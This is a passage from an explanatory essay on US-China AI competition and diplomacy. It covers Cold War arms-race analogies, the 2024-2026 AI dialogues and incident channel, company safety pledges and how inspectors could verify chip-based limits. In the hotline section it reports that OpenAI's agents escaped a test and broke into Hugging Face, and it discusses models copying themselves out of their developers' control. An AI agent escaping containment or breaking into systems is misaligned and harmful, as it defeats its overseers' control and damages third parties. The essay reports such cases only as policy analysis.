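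Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev deserves much of the blame. He boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages because he wanted to look strong without paying for a real arsenal, but the boast gave his opponents in Washington an argument for building one.

The gap had disappeared from intelligence reports by the end of 1961, but America kept building. By 1967 it had 1,054 intercontinental missiles on land and hundreds more on submarines. That year Robert McNamara, the defence secretary who oversaw most of the build-up, said America would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. He also said that each side's build-up led the other to respond. The Soviet Union expanded its own force and overtook America in land-based missiles around 1970. A 1972 agreement allowed the Soviet Union about 1,600 of them, roughly 50% more than America.

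This is the better case for the self-fulfilling claim, because the gap Americans imagined in 1958 became real about twelve years later. It is not conclusive, because the Soviet Union had its own reasons to build missiles, including its humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis and a powerful arms industry. Harold Brown, a later defence secretary, complained that the Soviets kept building whether America built or cut back.

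### When the rival was real

Two examples of an exaggerated threat could be selective, since the United States has also underestimated a rival. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet atomic bomb. The Soviet Union tested one the following month, nearly four years earlier than that.

The next decision, whether to build the hydrogen bomb, came close to testing whether American restraint would lead the Soviets to hold back. In October 1949 a committee of scientists led by Robert Oppenheimer advised the US government not to develop the weapon, which could be hundreds of times more powerful than the atomic bomb. Two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to build it. President Harry Truman went ahead in January 1950. The physicist Andrei Sakharov had been working on a Soviet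 hydrogen bomb since 1948 and later won the Nobel Peace Prize for defending human rights. He wrote in his memoirs that an American pause would not have stopped Stalin, because Soviet leaders would have taken it for a trick or a sign of weakness.

If Sakharov was right, Stalin would have raced to build the hydrogen bomb no matter what America did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do when it is certain its rival will race regardless, but they think such certainty is unrealistic today. Stalin is a poor guide to what Xi Jinping would do, and a leader who ordered a hydrogen bomb could expect to keep control of it, which may not be true of advanced AI.

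Biological weapons are the hardest case for those who favour restraint. President Richard Nixon gave up America's in 1969, and in 1972 both superpowers signed a treaty banning them. The Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people.

Ken Alibek, who helped run the Soviet biological weapons programme, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were also violating the Biological Weapons Convention. The treaty had no inspections that could have shown them otherwise. In December 1991 Alibek toured the old American sites with a Soviet delegation, saw that the American programme had ended, and changed his mind.

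## What have Washington and Beijing done to limit the danger?

By December 2026 the American and Chinese governments had agreed to talk about AI, to warn each other of serious incidents, and to keep people in charge of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They had not agreed to limit what either country may build.

### Geneva and Lima

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Washington sent Tarun Chhabra, one of the people behind the chip controls, while Yang Tao, who ran the foreign ministry's North America department, led the Chinese side. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two sides published no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

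On 16 November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already said this in 2022, but China had not. The promise required little change, since neither government was known to be planning to hand that decision to a machine, and it included no way to verify compliance. Still, both governments put it in their published accounts of the meeting. Even this agreement had been uncertain, because China had suspended its arms control talks with Washington four months earlier over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

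### Beijing and Washington, 2026

When Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the two countries agreed to start new talks on AI safety, according to Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, thought the visit had helped move AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue. American commentary was less positive. DigiChina, a forum of specialists at Stanford, saw "uncertain promise" in the new channels in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, and Stan (2026) noted in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that nobody had signed anything.

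The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September, during the eighth round of their trade consultations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side and proposed a system of alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. Tying AI to trade put the AI talks on a regular schedule, but a dispute over tariffs could interrupt them, as the dispute over Taiwan interrupted the nuclear talks.

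Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. He urged safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two governments nevertheless announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, each in its own words. The American text is a fact sheet, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes it beside the statement from China's State Council, and the two differ in small ways:

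| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House also said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The term does not appear in the Chinese statement or in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the announcement by the state news agency Xinhua. The dialogue covers AI in general, despite its American name.

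Neither text defines an "incident." Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, noticed this gap in the fact sheet. Berkowitz adds that nobody has explained what each side would have to tell the other. At the summit, the two countries also promised to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The memorandum might matter as much as the AI channel if an automated weapon caused a clash at sea.

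Officials soon made clear that they wanted the dialogue to stay limited. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Two days after the announcement, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether talks between two countries were enough to govern AI worldwide. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the United Nations should be the main channel (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Beijing therefore sees the dialogue as an addition to global rules, rather than a substitute for them as Washington does.

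### Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent described a more ambitious agenda. The two sides expected to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips for China, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

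Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should "strengthen communication and coordination" against the safety risks of AI and make sure that it always stays under human control. The account mentions no reply from Trump on the subject. The same day, Trump told the assembled leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI.

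Xi asked for coordination on AI safety but did not propose a rule that would bind China. Trump rejected global rules, though he did not reject talks. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) presents these as opposite approaches, but the two men were addressing slightly different questions. Each position also suits the leader who holds it. China trails in models and chips, so it would lose less than America if everyone slowed down. America is ahead, which gives Trump an obvious reason to dislike limits.

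The next day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also reached an agreement about military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him giving two versions of it, that people should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" should start without a person. Only the first version would clearly cover a drone choosing a tank to hit. The second would allow a commander to launch a thousand drones and leave every later decision to them.

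If either version is accurate, it goes further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But in 2024 both governments published the same commitment, while the Chinese account of this meeting omits the new one. Xi's call for human control is consistent with Bessent's description but does not confirm it. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week later, neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

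A report that the two leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI has even less support. The phrase comes from *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), published by BigGo Finance, a site that collects financial news. It does not appear in the Chinese account or in the Reuters report of Bessent's interview. Bessent was listing the trip's achievements and would have had good reason to mention such an agreement.

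It is also unclear whether the two governments have held a round of the dialogue since September. On 17 November the talks were still to come, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A week later the Chinese magazine *Caixin* still described the next round as due that month. Neither government seems to have announced that this round took place. The leaders may have counted their own conversation in Shenzhen as the next round, since Bessent had said beforehand that their meeting would advance the dialogue.

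Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Tariffs are likely to take up much of their meeting, because the two sides still have to settle a set of import duty cuts and the future of their trade truce. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) dates the truce to 10 January. The wider summit is unlikely to produce AI rules, because the American hosts have asked the G20 not to govern the technology.

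### The hotline of 1963

Some commentators have compared the incident channel to the Cold War's "red telephone," which was actually a teleprinter link. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, Washington needed about twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Nikita Khrushchev, and Khrushchev announced his final decision over Radio Moscow partly because that was quicker. Washington and Moscow agreed on a direct link in June 1963 and opened it that August. They chose text over speech so that each side could translate carefully and think before replying.

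The value of the hotline between Washington and Moscow became clear in the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, in what Israel said was a mistake, and the American fleet sent aircraft towards the ship. Soviet officers could have taken those aircraft as a sign that America was entering the war. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow where they were going and why.

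An AI incident could need the same kind of message. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. If an American company's agents escaped and broke into a Chinese bank, Chinese officials would see a skilled attack coming from American computers and might assume that the US government had ordered it. US officials could send a prompt warning explaining whose agents these were and how to block them. An embarrassed government might prefer to stay silent, but it would risk retaliation for an attack it had not ordered.

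A hotline cannot make the other side tell the truth or even answer. When Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Jimmy Carter used the hotline to protest, and Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for the troops, although Soviet forces had just killed that government's leader. After an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter in April 2001, Chinese officials did not take the American ambassador's calls for hours. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country.

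A government may be the last to learn of a problem with AI, a difficulty that missiles did not pose. In 1963 each government owned its missiles, but private companies run the most capable AI, and even OpenAI was slow to understand what its agents were doing this summer. Governments can tell each other about AI problems only if companies have noticed and reported them, so a channel between governments depends on each country's reporting rules.

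The missing definition of an incident is a smaller flaw than critics suggest. The 1963 US–Soviet hotline agreement said only that the link was for "time of emergency", and the hotline worked. In 1971 the two countries added an agreement that named the events each had to report at once, including an accident that might lead to a nuclear explosion and signs of interference with early-warning systems. Washington and Beijing could agree on a similar list for AI. It might start with a model that has copied itself outside its developer's control, or an AI attack on a power grid or a nuclear command system.

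Analysts who value the channel tend to stress the habits it creates. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, sees the September agreements as an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", so that it rests on more than the friendship of two leaders. He is quoted in the Associated Press's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), which also calls the Chinese statement "light on details". Former American officials argue in Chow's article that talks give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses, though Chinese officials can presumably learn about America in the same way. Before the September summit, Campbell judged in *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal* (2026) that a sweeping deal to slow AI was unlikely but that cooperation on its worst risks was possible.

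Sceptics rely mostly on the lack of public detail. EconoTimes notes that public statements leave out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasts the private talks with Trump's public rejection of guardrails. These are good reasons to doubt that the channel is ready for use, but a working one would lower the risk of war through a misunderstanding. It would do much less about loss of control, because a warning that an AI has escaped does not help anyone catch it. The channel would also not slow the race.

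### Promises by companies and other countries

The American government's main domestic step is the White House accord of 29 September, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. Under its first deadlines, which Reuters reported in early December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Auditors could catch a company ignoring its own rules, a check that no arrangement with Beijing provides. The accord does not bind Chinese companies, and an American company that broke its promise would mainly risk displeasing the president.

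Chinese companies have made similar promises. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. Z.ai had already signed the same pledge as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Its signatories promised to state in advance what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. Companies in both countries have made stronger promises than either government has, although no one can force them to keep those promises.

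France led a broader effort, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November. Six countries and ten companies signed it, among them Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The Next Web reported that the pledge includes outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but no deadlines or common limits on risk. The alerts could still be useful, since an escaped AI could do damage in any country.

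Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The talks work by consensus, so any one military power can block an agreement. They had produced no ban by August 2026, when the heads of the UN and the Red Cross repeated their appeal. Canada and other states got around this obstacle in 1997 by negotiating a ban on anti-personnel mines outside the UN talks. Most countries have joined that ban, but the United States and China never did, and they might also stay out of an autonomous weapons treaty negotiated the same way.

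### What inspectors could count

Any agreement that limited AI would need a way to catch cheating, and missiles are easier to count than AI systems. A silo takes months to dig and shows up in satellite photographs. The first Soviet–American limits on long-range missiles, in 1972, relied on such photographs, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its missile launchers from them. Later treaties added inspections. Under the last, New START, inspectors could visit a base at short notice and count the warheads on a missile.

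An AI model is a file that someone can copy onto a few disks in an afternoon, and photographs of a data centre don't show whether it is training a new model, answering customers or simulating the weather. Military uses are no easier to check, because a software update can turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one. An inspector could count every drone in a warehouse and still not know whether the country was keeping the promise that Bessent described.

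The hardware is easier to count. Training the most advanced models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which only a few factories can make. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the most advanced of these chips. Large data centres also need power lines and cooling equipment that are visible by satellite. But analysts can make only a rough count from this evidence. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's site at Horinger ranged from 36,000 to 141,000 chips of a standard type, so if a treaty had capped each site at 100,000, analysts could not have said whether China was complying.

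Inspectors on the ground could do better. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed that AI chips should occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are working on. The owner would keep a record of each training run, and inspectors would check that the record explained the fingerprints and rerun short stretches of the training to make sure it was genuine. They would not need to examine every chip. If a fraction *f* of the chips took part in a forbidden run and inspectors checked *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one would be

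1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1 percent of the chips were involved, checking a sample of 300 would catch the run about 95 percent of the time, however many thousands of chips there were. This works only if the inspectors know where all the chips are and nobody has tampered with them. The sample would not include chips smuggled into a secret data centre. Each side would also worry that the other's inspectors had come to steal its models, which is less of a worry with inspections of missile bases.

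A limit based on chips also goes out of date. If better methods cut the number of chips needed for a given model by two thirds every year, a cap of 100,000 chips would have to fall to about 11,000 within two years to keep the same model out of reach. By then, many more companies and countries would own enough hardware to break the rule.

In a November article for *Caixin*, the law professor Gilad Abiri, an early critic of the race narrative, argues that the dialogue should turn next to what developers must do before they release a system. Rules about released models would be easier to check, because foreigners can test a model once it is public. American officials have already tested DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models, and Chinese laboratories could examine American ones if they had access to them. Such tests would reveal nothing about models that a company or an army kept to itself, including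 the American companies' strongest.

The chip controls may gradually remove one of the best sources of information about China's chip supply. Nvidia keeps records of the chips it sells under licence to China, but Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of them while building up their own supply. Foreigners can only estimate what Huawei makes, and among the estimates for 2026 cited by David Feith of the Hudson Institute, the highest is more than twice the lowest.
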